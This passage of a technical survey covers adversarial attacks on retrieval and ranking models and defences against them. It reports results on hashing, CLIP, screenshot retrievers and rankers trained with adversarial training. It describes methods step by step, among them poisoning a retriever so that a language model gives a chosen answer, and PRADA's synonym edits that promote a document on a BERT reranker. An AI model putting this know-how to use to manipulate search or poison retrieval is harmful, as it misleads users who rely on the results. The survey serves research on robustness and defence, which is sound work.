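Each entry is the average score over 93 to 204 attacks. An unaltered query would score about 0, because half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. A score of 0.390 means that about 70% of the pairs were in the right order, and 0.039 means 52%. The attack can partly rearrange a few products, but it has almost no effect on the order of 25.

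Even the result for five products may be partly due to luck over many attempts. On the Online Products ranker, trying random changes and keeping the best gave a score of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the method used on JD and Bing. The paper does not report this comparison for either service.

### Hash-based retrieval: transfer without queries

Many large image collections store a short binary code for each image, because codes take up little space and are quick to compare. A hashing network converts each image into a code of K values, each +1 or −1. The Hamming distance between two images is the number of positions where their codes differ.

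*You See What I Want You to See* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) studies systems that return every image whose hash code is within a Hamming distance of 5 from the query's. The attacker alters an image until its code is close to those of a chosen class, then gets it into the database, for example by posting it where a search engine will collect it. People who search with a picture from that class may then receive the attacker's image. The attacker never queries the target system, so the results measure only transfer.

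In a first test, existing attacks crafted on one network succeeded on another less than 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for ordinary classifiers. The distance limit helps explain the gap. A transferred change that moves an item half the necessary distance would still raise it partway up an ordinary ranked list, but here it achieves nothing. Many of the failed images had codes that were not close to any class.

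The result also depends on how far apart the image and target start. Xiao and Wang call an image and a target a vulnerable pair if they start between 5 and 18 apart on the attacker's own network. After the attack, the average distance on the other network was around 16 for these pairs and 25 for the rest, so even a typical vulnerable pair stayed well outside the limit.

They also noticed that altered images tended to transfer better if the attack still worked on the surrogate with random noise added. Their own attack therefore looks for a change that reaches the target both with and without noise. They tested it on hashing versions of six networks, with a budget of 32/255, and counted a success when the altered image retrieved at least ten images of the target class.

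| | New attack, white-box | PGD, transferred | New attack, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable pairs | 99–100% | 11.1% | 16.9% |
| Other pairs | 79–100% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

For vulnerable pairs, the new attack transferred 32% of the time from DenseNet-161 to ResNet-101, but only 4.7% in the other direction. An attacker can find vulnerable pairs without access to the target, but relying on them restricts which searches the image can appear in. For an arbitrary target, the attack fails about 98% of the time even with a budget four times the common 8/255.

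Later papers on hashing attacks report target mean average precision, which is high when images with the target's label fill the top of the search results. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) found that perturbations worked about equally well on hash codes of a different length if the architecture stayed the same. They transferred much less between architectures. Perturbations crafted on AlexNet raised the score on VGG-11 by 8.84 points, compared with 0.47 points for those from an earlier attack.

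Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DiffHash*, report far better transfer. Their attack edits an image inside a diffusion model (a type of image generator), guided by a written description of the target, then converts the result back into pixels. On five networks other than the one attacked, it scored 61% to 67%, compared with 7% to 9% for unaltered images and 9% to 12% for two early pixel attacks. The paper gives a budget of 8/255 for its comparisons, but the published algorithm has no step that enforces a limit on each pixel, so some of the gain may come from larger changes.

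### Image-text models

CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, has one network for images and another for text. Training places a photograph and its caption close together in a shared space, so people can search photographs with words. ALBEF and TCL also align images with text but add a component that processes the two together.

In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared nine attacks on these models using Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255 and replace one word of the caption, but had no access to the target model. An attack succeeded if it made the first result wrong.

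Shen and colleagues' own attack transferred best. An ordinary gradient attack follows only the current gradient, which may lead to a change that works only on the surrogate. Shen and colleagues mix the current gradient with those from earlier steps in random proportions, try the resulting directions, and keep the ones that make the attack stronger than no change. They also crop, shift and add noise to the image at each step. For the text, they try replacements for every word, whereas earlier attacks concentrated on the word that seemed most important.

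The table shows the success rates of this attack. In each cell, the first figure is for using an image to find captions, and the second is for using a caption to find images.

| Crafted on | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | CLIP (ResNet-101) | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 100% / 100% (white-box) | 84% / 85% | 32% / 50% | 34% / 53% |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 69% / 75% | 100% / 100% (white-box) | 25% / 42% | 26% / 47% |
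| ALBEF | 62% / 70% | 67% / 72% | 100% / 100% (white-box) | 75% / 80% |
| TCL | 62% / 67% | 66% / 70% | 69% / 76% | 100% / 100% (white-box) |

Examples transfer well between the two CLIP models and between ALBEF and TCL. They transfer much better from ALBEF and TCL to CLIP than in the other direction, so a test in one direction is weak evidence about the other. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) similarly found little room for improvement between related models, and clearer gains between CLIP and models like ALBEF. Attacks have improved quickly. When crafted on the first CLIP model, the oldest attack in the comparison, from 2022, averaged 23%, and the newest averaged 56%.

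However, these figures combine a changed image with a changed caption. Shen and colleagues tested the two separately, using examples crafted on CLIP and tested on TCL. The image change alone succeeded 14% and 19% of the time in the two search directions, and the single replaced word alone succeeded 20% and 40% of the time. Without the mixed gradients and the cropping, shifting and noise, the image change succeeded 5% and 9% of the time.

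A seller controls the product photograph but not what shoppers type, so the lower figures are the ones that apply to manipulating a shop's search results. Replacing a word in a caption can also change its meaning, and a different first result may then be correct.

Tests of defences also suggest that the text is the stronger part of these attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that compressing images or reducing their colour depth did little to stop transferred attacks on retrieval, while deleting or replacing the altered words helped most. That defence assumes the defender knows which words the attacker changed. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which also tests more robust CLIP encoders, found that an attacker with white-box access could worsen the results of ordinary CLIP models by changing only one or two characters of a query.

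All these attacks are designed to displace a correct result. Promoting a chosen image is a different task, and the clearest evidence on it comes from document search.

### Screenshots of documents

Some recent search systems embed a screenshot of each page instead of extracting its text. DSE computes one vector per page, while ColPali computes many and compares each part of the query with the part of the page that matches it best. An attacker can therefore promote a document by changing its pixels without altering its words.

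Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, attacked the screenshot retrievers DSE and ColPali with white-box access. They started from the least relevant of about 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots. When they optimised a screenshot for ten similar queries, it came first for all ten every time. When they optimised one for about 30,000 training queries, it reached the top ten for 41.9% of new queries on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali. The attack could change any pixel by any amount, and the strongest versions were visibly distorted.

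They then added a screenshot optimised on Wikipedia to ten other collections. On DSE, it reached the top five for 69% of queries in one collection but only 0.06% in another. This tests transfer between collections and queries on the same model, so it doesn't show what would happen on a different retriever.

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, did test different retrievers, namely a large CLIP model, ColPali, and GME, which its developers built from a model that processes both images and text. They studied systems in which a language model answers questions using the page that the retriever ranks first. The attacker adds one altered page, which must rank first for a chosen question and make the language model give a chosen answer. The budget was 8/255, and the collection had 1,000 pages.

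| How the attacker made the page | First on CLIP | First on ColPali | First on GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Attack on several retrievers, including the target | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Attack on other retrievers only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Request to GPT-5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Each white-box figure comes from five starting pages, so 60% means three out of five. The attack did not transfer, whether the attacker used one surrogate or several, and the altered page never reached the target model's top five. Including the target among the attacked models helped, but the page still never came first on GME. In classification, Liu, Chen and colleagues had improved targeted transfer by attacking several networks together, but here the budget may have been too small for the attack to succeed even on the models it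 was optimised against.

When the attacker had no access to the target, the pages from Gemini and GPT-5 did much better. The attacker asked these models to create an image that would match the question and lead to the chosen answer. Shereen and colleagues attribute the success to readable text in the images, which several retrievers can recognise. Such a page needs no hidden perturbation. But the method succeeded only 1% of the time when one page had to rank first for five related questions.

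They also tried to make one page rank first for every question. With white-box access, this worked for 90% to 98% of new questions on CLIP, but for none on ColPali or GME. On ColPali, the page reached the top five for only about 5% of questions, whereas Zhuang and colleagues achieved about 20% in a far larger collection. Zhuang and colleagues' attack had no tight limit on pixel changes, was trained on 30,000 questions instead of 80, and didn't have to control a language model's answer. ColPali's resistance to the more restricted attack is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

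The complete failure of transfer may be partly due to how success was measured. A page that rose from 900th place to 50th would still count as a failure, whereas the 2020 transfer tests on digits credited an attack for any rise in average rank. Promotion also requires the page to beat every other candidate, while the attacks on CLIP and ALBEF only had to make the first result wrong.

The design of the retrievers may also matter. ColPali and GME are both built from models that process images and text together, so Gupta and colleagues' explanation of why image jailbreaks seem not to transfer between such models may apply here too. Shereen and colleagues did not test that explanation, and attacks might still transfer to some extent with a larger budget or a closer surrogate.

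## 2022 to 2026: stronger adversarial training for image rankers and its price

ACT, the best defence of 2021, halved a ranker's R@1 on unaltered bird photographs and still left it easy to attack. Researchers have since looked for stronger training attacks that don't make the ranker collapse, and for ways to preserve more of its ranking quality. They have tested their rankers almost entirely with white-box attacks, so we know little about how well the newer defences resist transferred examples.

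### Perturbing a triplet to a chosen difficulty

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, define the hardness of a triplet with query q, match p and non-match n as

H = d(q, p) − d(q, n)

The triplet loss is then [β + H]+, so an attack that raises the hardness H raises the loss. Training in the style of Mądry and colleagues would raise H as far as the perturbation budget allows, which tends to make rankers collapse. ACT raises the loss only indirectly, by pulling the match and the non-match together, and it needs many PGD steps to work well.

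Zhou and Patel's method, hardness manipulation, attacks the triplet directly but stops at a chosen level of hardness. It looks for perturbations of all three images that minimise

([H_target − H̃]+)²

where H̃ is the hardness of the altered triplet. While H̃ is below the target, every PGD step goes in the same direction as a step that maximises the triplet loss. Once H̃ reaches the target, the gradient is zero and the attack stops. With embeddings of length one, hardness cannot exceed 2, so a target of 2 gives Mądry and colleagues' method. A target equal to the triplet's own hardness gives ordinary training.

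In the earlier two-dimensional example, the match is 0.6 from the query and the non-match is 0.8 away. The hardness is −0.2, so the loss is zero with β = 0.2. If the target hardness is −0.1, the attack could stop after moving the match out to 0.65 and the non-match in to 0.75, which gives a loss of 0.1. The unrestricted attack raised the loss to 1.0.

Zhou and Patel first took the target from another triplet with the same query, chosen by a method that tends to pick harder examples. They tried 20 combinations of selection methods on the CUB collection of bird photographs. Training collapsed with ten of them, and only two of the others made the ranker much more robust. In both, the target came from semi-hard triplets, in which the match is nearer than the non-match but by less than the margin β (a hardness between −β and 0).

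This range probably works because it keeps a working ranker's loss below β, the loss of a collapsed ranker. If the target is exactly zero, a successful attack removes that advantage. When Zhou and Patel fixed the target at zero, the ranker collapsed, with an R@1 of 0.8%.

ACT also aims for a hardness of zero but usually avoids collapse. Its attack is harder to carry out because it leaves the query fixed (Zhou, 2022, *Supplementary Material*). The attack may therefore often fall short of zero, which would protect the ranker from collapse but also weaken its training.

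The final method raises the target as training proceeds. If ℓ is the loss at the previous training step, the settings that Zhou and Patel used amount to

H_target = −min(ℓ, β)

Early in training, the loss is high and the target is −0.2, so the ranker gets weak adversarial examples while it learns to tell images apart. When the loss falls to 0.05, the target is −0.05 and the examples are stronger.

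The gradual increase makes only a small difference. With eight PGD steps, it gave an R@1 of 38.0% on CUB and an Empirical Robustness Score (ERS) of 32.4, compared with 36.8% and 33.8 for a constant target of −0.1. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the difficulty, whether or not the limit changes over time.

Zhou and Patel also added a loss term that penalises the ranker if an attack moves the query farther from its original position than the match is. With 32 PGD steps, the term raised the ERS by 1.1 points on CARS, the collection of car photographs, and by 0.1 on CUB, but lowered it by 0.2 on Stanford Online Products. R@1 fell by 0.9 to 2.1 points, and they found that the term made the ranker more prone to collapse.

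### Perturbing the query and the candidates separately

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, argue that hardness manipulation still trains the ranker on weak examples because it spreads the perturbation across three images. Suppose the query lies on a straight line between the match and the non-match, and the attack has to raise the hardness by 0.4. If it moves only the query, it must shift it by 0.2, which takes the query farther from the match and closer to the non-match. If it moves only the two candidates, it must shift each by 0.2. If it moves all three images, it shifts each by only 0.1, so the ranker never learns to withstand the larger shifts.

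The CA-TRIDE method alternates between altering the matches and non-matches in one batch and the queries in the next. This attack was so strong that, without a safeguard, R@1 on CUB fell to 0.8%.

The safeguard is a measure that Tian and colleagues call collapseness. It resembles hardness, but averages the distances over a batch and gives the nearest images the most weight:

C = (weighted average of d(q, p)) − (weighted average of d(q, n))

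The weight of an image at distance d is exp(−λ(d − d_min)), where d_min is the distance of the nearest image of that kind. With λ = 10, the value used on CUB, an image 0.1 farther away than the nearest one counts about 37% as much. Tian and colleagues treat a positive C as a warning of collapse and stop the attack when C reaches zero. In their comparison, a ranker trained with a limit on collapseness kept working, while one trained with a limit on ordinary hardness collapsed.

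The third part of CA-TRIDE is a pair of extra terms that make the attack and the training concentrate on the nearer half of the candidates when the queries are altered. Without these terms, the ranker had an R@1 of 32.7% and an ERS of 33.3 on CUB, compared with 34.9% and 36.0 for hardness manipulation. Separate perturbation and the collapseness limit alone therefore do not explain CA-TRIDE's lead over hardness manipulation.

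CA-TRIDE needs 16 PGD steps instead of 32. Training it on CUB took 470 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 550 for hardness manipulation.

### What a robustness score rewards

Tian and colleagues also criticise the ERS because it records only the result of an attack, without regard to the starting point. They propose the Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS), which measures how much of the attacker's goal the ranker prevents:

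ARS = 1 − (result − start) / (goal − start)

For example, one attack aimed to reduce an ACT-trained ranker's R@1 on product photographs from 47.5% to zero, but reduced it only to 21.2%. The ranker therefore prevented 44.6% of the intended damage and receives 44.6 points, compared with 21.2 under the ERS.

This makes rankers with different starting points easier to compare, but it removes a penalty for poor rankings. A ranker whose R@1 falls from 10% to 5% gets the same ARS as one whose R@1 falls from 80% to 40%. R@1 for unaltered images is therefore even more important for interpreting the ARS than for interpreting the ERS.

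The ARS omits two of the ten ERS measurements, including the cosine between a disguised query and its target. Tian and colleagues argue that cosine is unsuitable for rankers trained with Euclidean distance. That objection is weak if the embeddings have length one, as they do in Zhou and Patel's work, because cosine and Euclidean distance then rank images in the same order.

A better reason to distrust this measurement is that the cosine similarity of 0.97 reached by the attack mostly reflects how close together the embeddings already were. In the CA-TRIDE ranker, the embeddings of birds of different species are 0.287 apart on average, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.96 for embeddings of length one.

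But omitting the measurement also hides a difference between the defences. The same attack reached only 0.75 against the ranker trained with hardness manipulation, so its embeddings must be more spread out. CA-TRIDE seems to gain some of its robustness while shrinking the embedding space, a mild form of what happens in a collapse.

The ERS has the opposite problem, because a fully collapsed ranker can still score well on it. The ranker that Zhou and Patel trained with a target of zero had an R@1 of 0.8% and an ERS of 29.7. A working ranker trained with semi-hard targets had an R@1 of 38.4% and almost the same ERS, 29.6.

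The table compares the three defences at a budget of 8/255. Hardness manipulation here means the full version, with the gradual target and the extra loss term.

| Collection | Measure | No defence | ACT | Hardness manipulation | CA-TRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | R@1, unaltered images | 53.9% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| CUB | ERS | 3.8 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| CUB | ARS | 3.5 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
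| CARS | R@1, unaltered images | 62.5% | 43.4% | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| CARS | ERS | 3.6 | 38.6 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| CARS | ARS | 2.8 | 41.4 | 52.9 | 57.2 |
| Online Products | R@1, unaltered images | 62.9% | 47.5% | 46.8% | 48.3% |
| Online Products | ERS | 4.0 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Online Products | ARS | 1.5 | 54.9 | 77.7 | 81.3 |

The top-ranked results improve most on the product photographs, where the four ERS measurements that concern them average 21.5 for ACT, 40.6 for hardness manipulation and 45.3 for CA-TRIDE. On CUB, the same four measurements average only 16.2 for hardness manipulation and 17.5 for CA-TRIDE, and both defences lower R@1 by 19 points.

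On CARS, robustness seems to reduce R@1 very little, but this is partly because the rankers were trained on different triplets. The undefended ranker in the table learned from randomly chosen triplets, whereas hardness manipulation used a method that picks harder ones. On CUB, that method alone raised an undefended ranker's R@1 from 53.9% to 55.7%. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of their high R@1 comes from this choice of triplets, so robustness probably reduces R@1 on CARS by more than the table shows.

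Adversarial training usually lowers performance on unaltered images, but *Advancing Deep Metric Learning with Adversarial Robustness* reports that its framework, MDProp, improves both this performance and robustness. MDProp trains on examples that an attack has moved towards several targets at once, and uses separate normalisation layers for the different kinds of input.

A defence that works for ranking may not work for other uses of the same embeddings. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) found that defences adapted from classifiers worked poorly when the embeddings were used to cluster images. The paper's method, which trains an ensemble of diverse models, did much better.

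Neither the ERS nor the ARS includes a transferred attack. Like the 2021 study, Zhou and Patel use white-box results as an upper limit on the damage that black-box attacks could do.

### A guarantee instead of a test

In *RetrievalGuard*, Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) instead looked for a certified defence. Such a defence comes with a proof that changing a query by less than a certain amount cannot turn a correct first result into a wrong one.

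The proof starts with the query's margin M, which is the distance to the nearest wrong candidate minus the distance to the nearest correct one. If an attack moves the query's embedding by less than M/2, its distance to each candidate changes by less than M/2. The nearest correct candidate therefore stays closer than any wrong one.

The next step is to limit how far the embedding can move. An ordinary network offers no useful limit, so RetrievalGuard adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their embeddings:

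g(x) = E[h(x + z)]

Here h is the original network and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Two images that differ only slightly produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, so their averages can't be far apart. If no embedding is longer than F, a change δ to the image moves the average by at most

2F · [2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to M/2 and solving for the size of δ gives the certified radius:

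r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + M / 8F)

In the two-dimensional example, the wrong candidate is 0.8 from the query and the correct one is 0.6 away, so M = 0.2. If these are averaged embeddings with F = 1 and σ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.0125. This radius limits the total length of the change, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over an image with 150,528 pixel values, each value can change by less than a hundredth of one step on the 255-point brightness scale.

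Adding more noise increases the radius, but r can't exceed about 1.35σ because M can't exceed 2F. A change of 8/255 to every pixel of an image that size has a total length of about 12.2. Certifying this change would require a σ of about 9, or nine times the full brightness range, and that much noise would hide the photograph. The formula therefore can't give useful protection against the budget in the table above.

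Certified accuracy is the share of queries that have a correct first result and a certified radius of at least a given size. Adding noise does not necessarily raise it, because noise also hides details that separate correct candidates from wrong ones and can reduce M.

The averaging also takes a lot of computation, because each noisy copy requires another run of the network. Wu and colleagues' error bound implies that about 14,000 copies are enough to estimate one 512-dimensional embedding to within 0.05 with 99.9% confidence, if F is 1. Fewer may be enough in practice.

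A certificate holds regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation, so it covers transferred examples, query attacks and white-box attacks equally. Gradient masking cannot produce a false result. But the certificate protects only against altered queries, so it gives no guarantee when a seller alters a product photograph in the collection.

### Keeping a pretrained encoder close to its original embeddings

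ACT, hardness manipulation and CA-TRIDE were all tested on ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Many retrieval systems now start from large pretrained encoders such as CLIP, which already produce useful embeddings. A developer can make such an encoder more robust while trying to preserve those embeddings.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with an existing method called FARE. If f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and f is the one in training, FARE minimises

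max over δ of ‖f₀(x) − f(x + δ)‖²

The attack alters an image to move its embedding as far as possible from where the original encoder placed the unaltered image, and training moves the embedding back toward that position. This method needs no labels or triplets, and it does not push the encoder toward collapse, because different images have different target positions.

Croce and colleagues trained encoders with a budget of 4/255 and used them to detect pornographic images by retrieval. The detector finds the most similar of 1,500 labelled images and copies its label (safe, unsafe or borderline). The attacker had the encoder's weights but not the labelled collection, and could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

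| Encoder | Unsafe images detected, no attack | Unsafe images detected, attack | Safe images recognised, no attack | Safe images recognised, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |

TeCoA is an adversarial training method that uses class names as labels. FARE gave better results here with and without an attack, probably because it preserves more of the original embedding space.

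FARE's robustness barely reduced performance in this test, but the task was easier than those in the earlier table. The detector only had to distinguish three broad categories, while a ranker on CUB has to tell similar bird species apart. Croce and colleagues also found that their robust CLIP encoders were less accurate than the originals as general-purpose classifiers.

Adversarial training improved results even without an attack on another task, in which encoders had to choose which of two pictures people would find more similar to a third. FARE raised one CLIP encoder's agreement with human judgements from 87.2% to 90.6%, and TeCoA raised it to 92.3%. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust encoders rely more on features that people also notice. If so, how much accuracy adversarial training loses on unattacked images may depend on whether a ranking task involves broad visual similarity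 or fine details.

A black-box attack that queries the model and uses no gradients did no better than the white-box attack in the similarity task. This is useful evidence against gradient masking, although it doesn't test transfer from another encoder.

### ARAFT: combining the anchor with a ranking loss

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) applied the same idea to rankers that work out where a photograph was taken. The ranker compares a camera image with a collection of photographs from known locations, and a robot or vehicle can use the best match to find its position. An attacker who changes the camera image could make that position wrong.

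They studied two recent models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, both built on the large pretrained encoder DINOv2. Neither had any useful robustness. A white-box attack with a budget of 1/255, the smallest they tested, reduced SuperVLAD's R@1 to 0.0% on all four test collections and BoQ's to at most 0.2%.

The attack alters only the query. It raises the score

s = m + (distance to the nearest correct photograph) − (distance to the nearest wrong one)

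where m is a margin. Kira and colleagues do not cut the score off at zero, as the triplet loss would. With a cut-off, the gradient would be zero for any query that the ranker answers correctly by a wide margin, so the attack would fail to start on exactly the queries that matter most.

Their defence is called anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning, or ARAFT. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_clean + L_rank + ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

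L_clean is the model's original training loss on unaltered images. The last part is FARE's anchor, which keeps the embedding of the altered query x′ close to the original model's embedding of the unaltered query x.

L_rank penalises the ranker when a correct photograph loses first place. Kira and colleagues use a smooth version of the rank. For a correct photograph p and its five nearest wrong rivals n, it is

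soft rank = 1 + Σ σ([d(x′, p) − d(x′, n)] / 0.05)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose there is one rival, at a distance of 0.8, and the correct photograph is at 0.6. The soft rank is about 1.02, close to first place. If an attack makes the rival 0.1 nearer than the correct photograph, the soft rank rises to about 1.88. The penalty grows once the soft rank passes 1.5.

Each location has several photographs in a training batch, and ARAFT applies this loss to the correct photograph farthest from the query. The closest one is often safe already, which leaves the model nothing to learn from, although protecting it would be enough because a search succeeds if any correct photograph comes first. Using the farthest photograph instead of the closest raised R@1 under attack by 5.2 points on the validation images.

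ARAFT trains the first epoch without attacks, then gradually increases the attack budget to 4/255 over five epochs. It also stops training if the new model's nearest neighbours overlap too little with the original's, which is a sign of collapse.

### Robustness within a limit on lost accuracy

Kira and colleagues compared ARAFT with plain adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues. The plain version uses the same attack, hardest photograph and schedule, but replaces the smooth rank loss with a triplet-like one and has no anchor. Unlike the direct adaptations of 2020 and 2021, it did not collapse. The gradual budget, the loss on unaltered images and the strong starting model may all have helped.

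Before the experiments, they decided that a defended model could lose at most 5 points of R@1 on unaltered validation images. They saved versions of each model during training and looked for the most robust one within this limit. They measured robustness as the average R@1 under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255.

ARAFT reached 47.3% on SuperVLAD and 55.3% on BoQ, while losing 4.6 and 4.7 points. No saved version of the plain method stayed within the limit on either model. After three epochs, the plain method had lost 9.5 points on SuperVLAD, compared with 2.2 for ARAFT. It eventually became more robust than ARAFT, but only after losing 14.3 points on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ.

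Kira and colleagues got no usable model from the plain method with either of the two learning rates they tried, but they don't report runs with a smaller training budget or a lower weight on the adversarial loss. Either change might have produced a model within the limit, though probably a less robust one.

Without the limit on lost accuracy, the comparison is more even. The table shows average R@1 over the four test collections for the most robust version of each model.

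| | SuperVLAD: original | SuperVLAD: plain | SuperVLAD: ARAFT | BoQ: original | BoQ: plain | BoQ: ARAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.2% | 61.7% | 71.9% | 87.9% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Attack at 2/255 | 0.0% | 46.4% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack at 4/255 | 0.0% | 32.0% | 22.8% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 26.0% |

Plain training lowers R@1 on unaltered images by about ten points more than ARAFT does, but it is 6 to 9 points more robust at 4/255. At 8/255, twice the perturbation size used in training, R@1 is 0.0% to 6.4% with ARAFT and 0.4% to 31.0% with plain training, depending on the model and collection. ARAFT is therefore the better choice for developers who expect small perturbations or rarely face attacks, but not for those who need to resist larger changes.

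The anchor seems to account for most of the difference. In a version of ARAFT that protected the closest photograph, removing the anchor left no usable model within the 5-point limit, while replacing the smooth rank loss with the triplet-like one had almost no effect. Kira and colleagues did not test the anchor without a rank loss, so we can't tell how much ARAFT improves on FARE applied to the same models.

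### Unfamiliar places and untested attacks

The 5-point limit applied to validation images from Copenhagen and San Francisco. The loss was often much larger elsewhere. The table lists how many points of R@1 each method lost on unaltered test images.

| Test collection | SuperVLAD: ARAFT | SuperVLAD: plain | BoQ: ARAFT | BoQ: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| MSLS (six other cities) | 9.4 | 22.7 | 9.4 | 21.9 |
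| Nordland | 17.0 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 41.0 |
| SPED | 21.1 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 29.3 |

ARAFT loses 17 to 24 points on Nordland and SPED, where the seasons and lighting differ greatly from those in the training images. Fine-tuning itself causes some of this loss, since a copy of SuperVLAD fine-tuned without attacks lost 6.5 points on Nordland and 1.8 on SPED. The rest comes from the adversarial training, which adds little robustness on Nordland. Under an attack of 4/255, ARAFT's R@1 there is only 3.7% for SuperVLAD and 4.9% for BoQ.

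Kira and colleagues recommend that developers measure the drop in performance on images from the place where they plan to use the model. They also suggest applying the anchor to unlabelled images from that place during training, but have not tested this.

They made four checks for gradient masking on the ARAFT version of SuperVLAD:

- A 100-step attack with adaptive step sizes and an ordinary 20-step PGD attack gave R@1 values within 0.4 points of each other at 4/255.
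- On MSLS, using 500 steps or three starting points did not change R@1 at all.
- With a budget of about 32/255, R@1 fell to zero.
- R@1 never rose as the budget grew.

These results make severe masking unlikely, but all four checks rely on the defended model's own gradients. Kira and colleagues state that they "did not run gradient-free or transfer attacks" against the ARAFT models. Transfer is a realistic concern for this kind of ranker, because in an earlier study they cite, single-step attacks transferred from another model harmed place-recognition systems, though less than attacks on the systems' own features did.

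An attacker could also use the original SuperVLAD and BoQ models as surrogates, since they are public and the anchor is designed to keep each defended model's embeddings close to the original's. This similarity might help perturbations transfer, or the adversarial training might remove the weaknesses they exploit. Testing this would only require running the existing attack on the public models and giving the altered queries to the defended ones.

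## 2022 to 2024: attacking text rankers through imitation models

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers attacked text rerankers by training an imitation model to reproduce the target's ranked lists, then using that model to decide how to edit a document. Reported success rates often exceed 90%, but success usually means any rise in rank, and one of the best-known attacks also queries the target during editing. The few tests that withheld access to the target show that some attacks depend almost entirely on imitation and others depend on it much less.

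### What changes when the input is text

An image attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. A text ranker also works with numbers, since it converts every word or part of a word into a vector, and the attacker can compute the gradient for that vector. But nearly all points in this space correspond to no word, so the attacker has to jump from one word to another. HotFlip, a method from research on text classifiers, estimates the effect of each jump. If e is the vector of the current word, e′ that of a replacement and ∇L the gradient of the attacker's loss, then

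change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

The attacker can compute this linear estimate quickly for a whole vocabulary. The estimate is rough because swapping one word for another is a large change, so attackers usually run the model on the best few dozen candidates before choosing one.

The edited text must also read naturally. Attackers may limit the number of changed words or the shift in meaning, and may also keep the text's perplexity low (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text). None of these limits guarantees that readers won't notice the edits. Even a one-word change can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel by 8/255 never changes what an image shows.

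An attacker can also simply paste the query into the document. This works extremely well on neural rerankers and promotes documents more than most of the attacks below, but people and spam filters are more likely to notice it.

### PRADA step by step

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, attacked a reranker based on BERT, a language model from Google. They had trained it on MS MARCO, a collection of web pages and short passages with real queries from Bing. The attacker sees the order of the top 100 results but no scores. The attack has five steps:

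1. The attacker sends the target a large set of queries and records the ranked lists.
2. The attacker labels the first result of each list as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, and trains a surrogate, also based on BERT, on these labels.
3. For the document to be promoted, the attacker computes the gradient of an attack loss for each word's vector. The words with the longest gradients count as the most important. The attacker keeps the top 50 in a web page or the top 20 in a passage.
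4. Three PGD steps on the surrogate shift the vectors of these words. For each word, the attacker lists synonyms and picks the one closest to the shifted vector.
5. The attacker swaps in the synonyms one at a time, submits the document to the target after each swap, and keeps the swap only if the document's rank improves.

The surrogate's training uses a hinge loss, which resembles the triplet loss with relevance scores s in place of distances:

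L = max(0, 1 − s(q, first result) + s(q, other result))

If the first result scores 2.0 and another scores 1.4, the loss is 0.4. The loss reaches zero once the first result leads by at least 1. The attack loss in step 3 has the same form, but it replaces the first result with the attacker's document and sums over all the documents competing with it. This is the text version of Zhou and colleagues' loss for raising a candidate.

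Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries, each with nine documents initially ranked between 11th and 100th. PRADA raised 96.7% of the web pages while changing 4.0% of their words, and 91.4% of the passages while changing 7.8%. In one example, a page about Japan's government rose from 60th to 35th. Overwriting part of the text with repeated query terms raised 93.1% of the pages and 99.5% of the passages. However, a spam detector at its strictest setting caught 99.4% of the pages altered this way, compared with only 19.2% of those altered by PRADA.

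These figures might suggest that the surrogate's gradients transfer almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues also tested versions of the attack with parts removed, and the results point to a different explanation:

| Version of the attack | Web pages raised | Passages raised |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRADA | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Random choice of words to replace | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Random shifts in place of PGD | 94.7% | 90.2% |
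| PGD, but no synonym list and no checks with the target | 39.6% | 47.8% |
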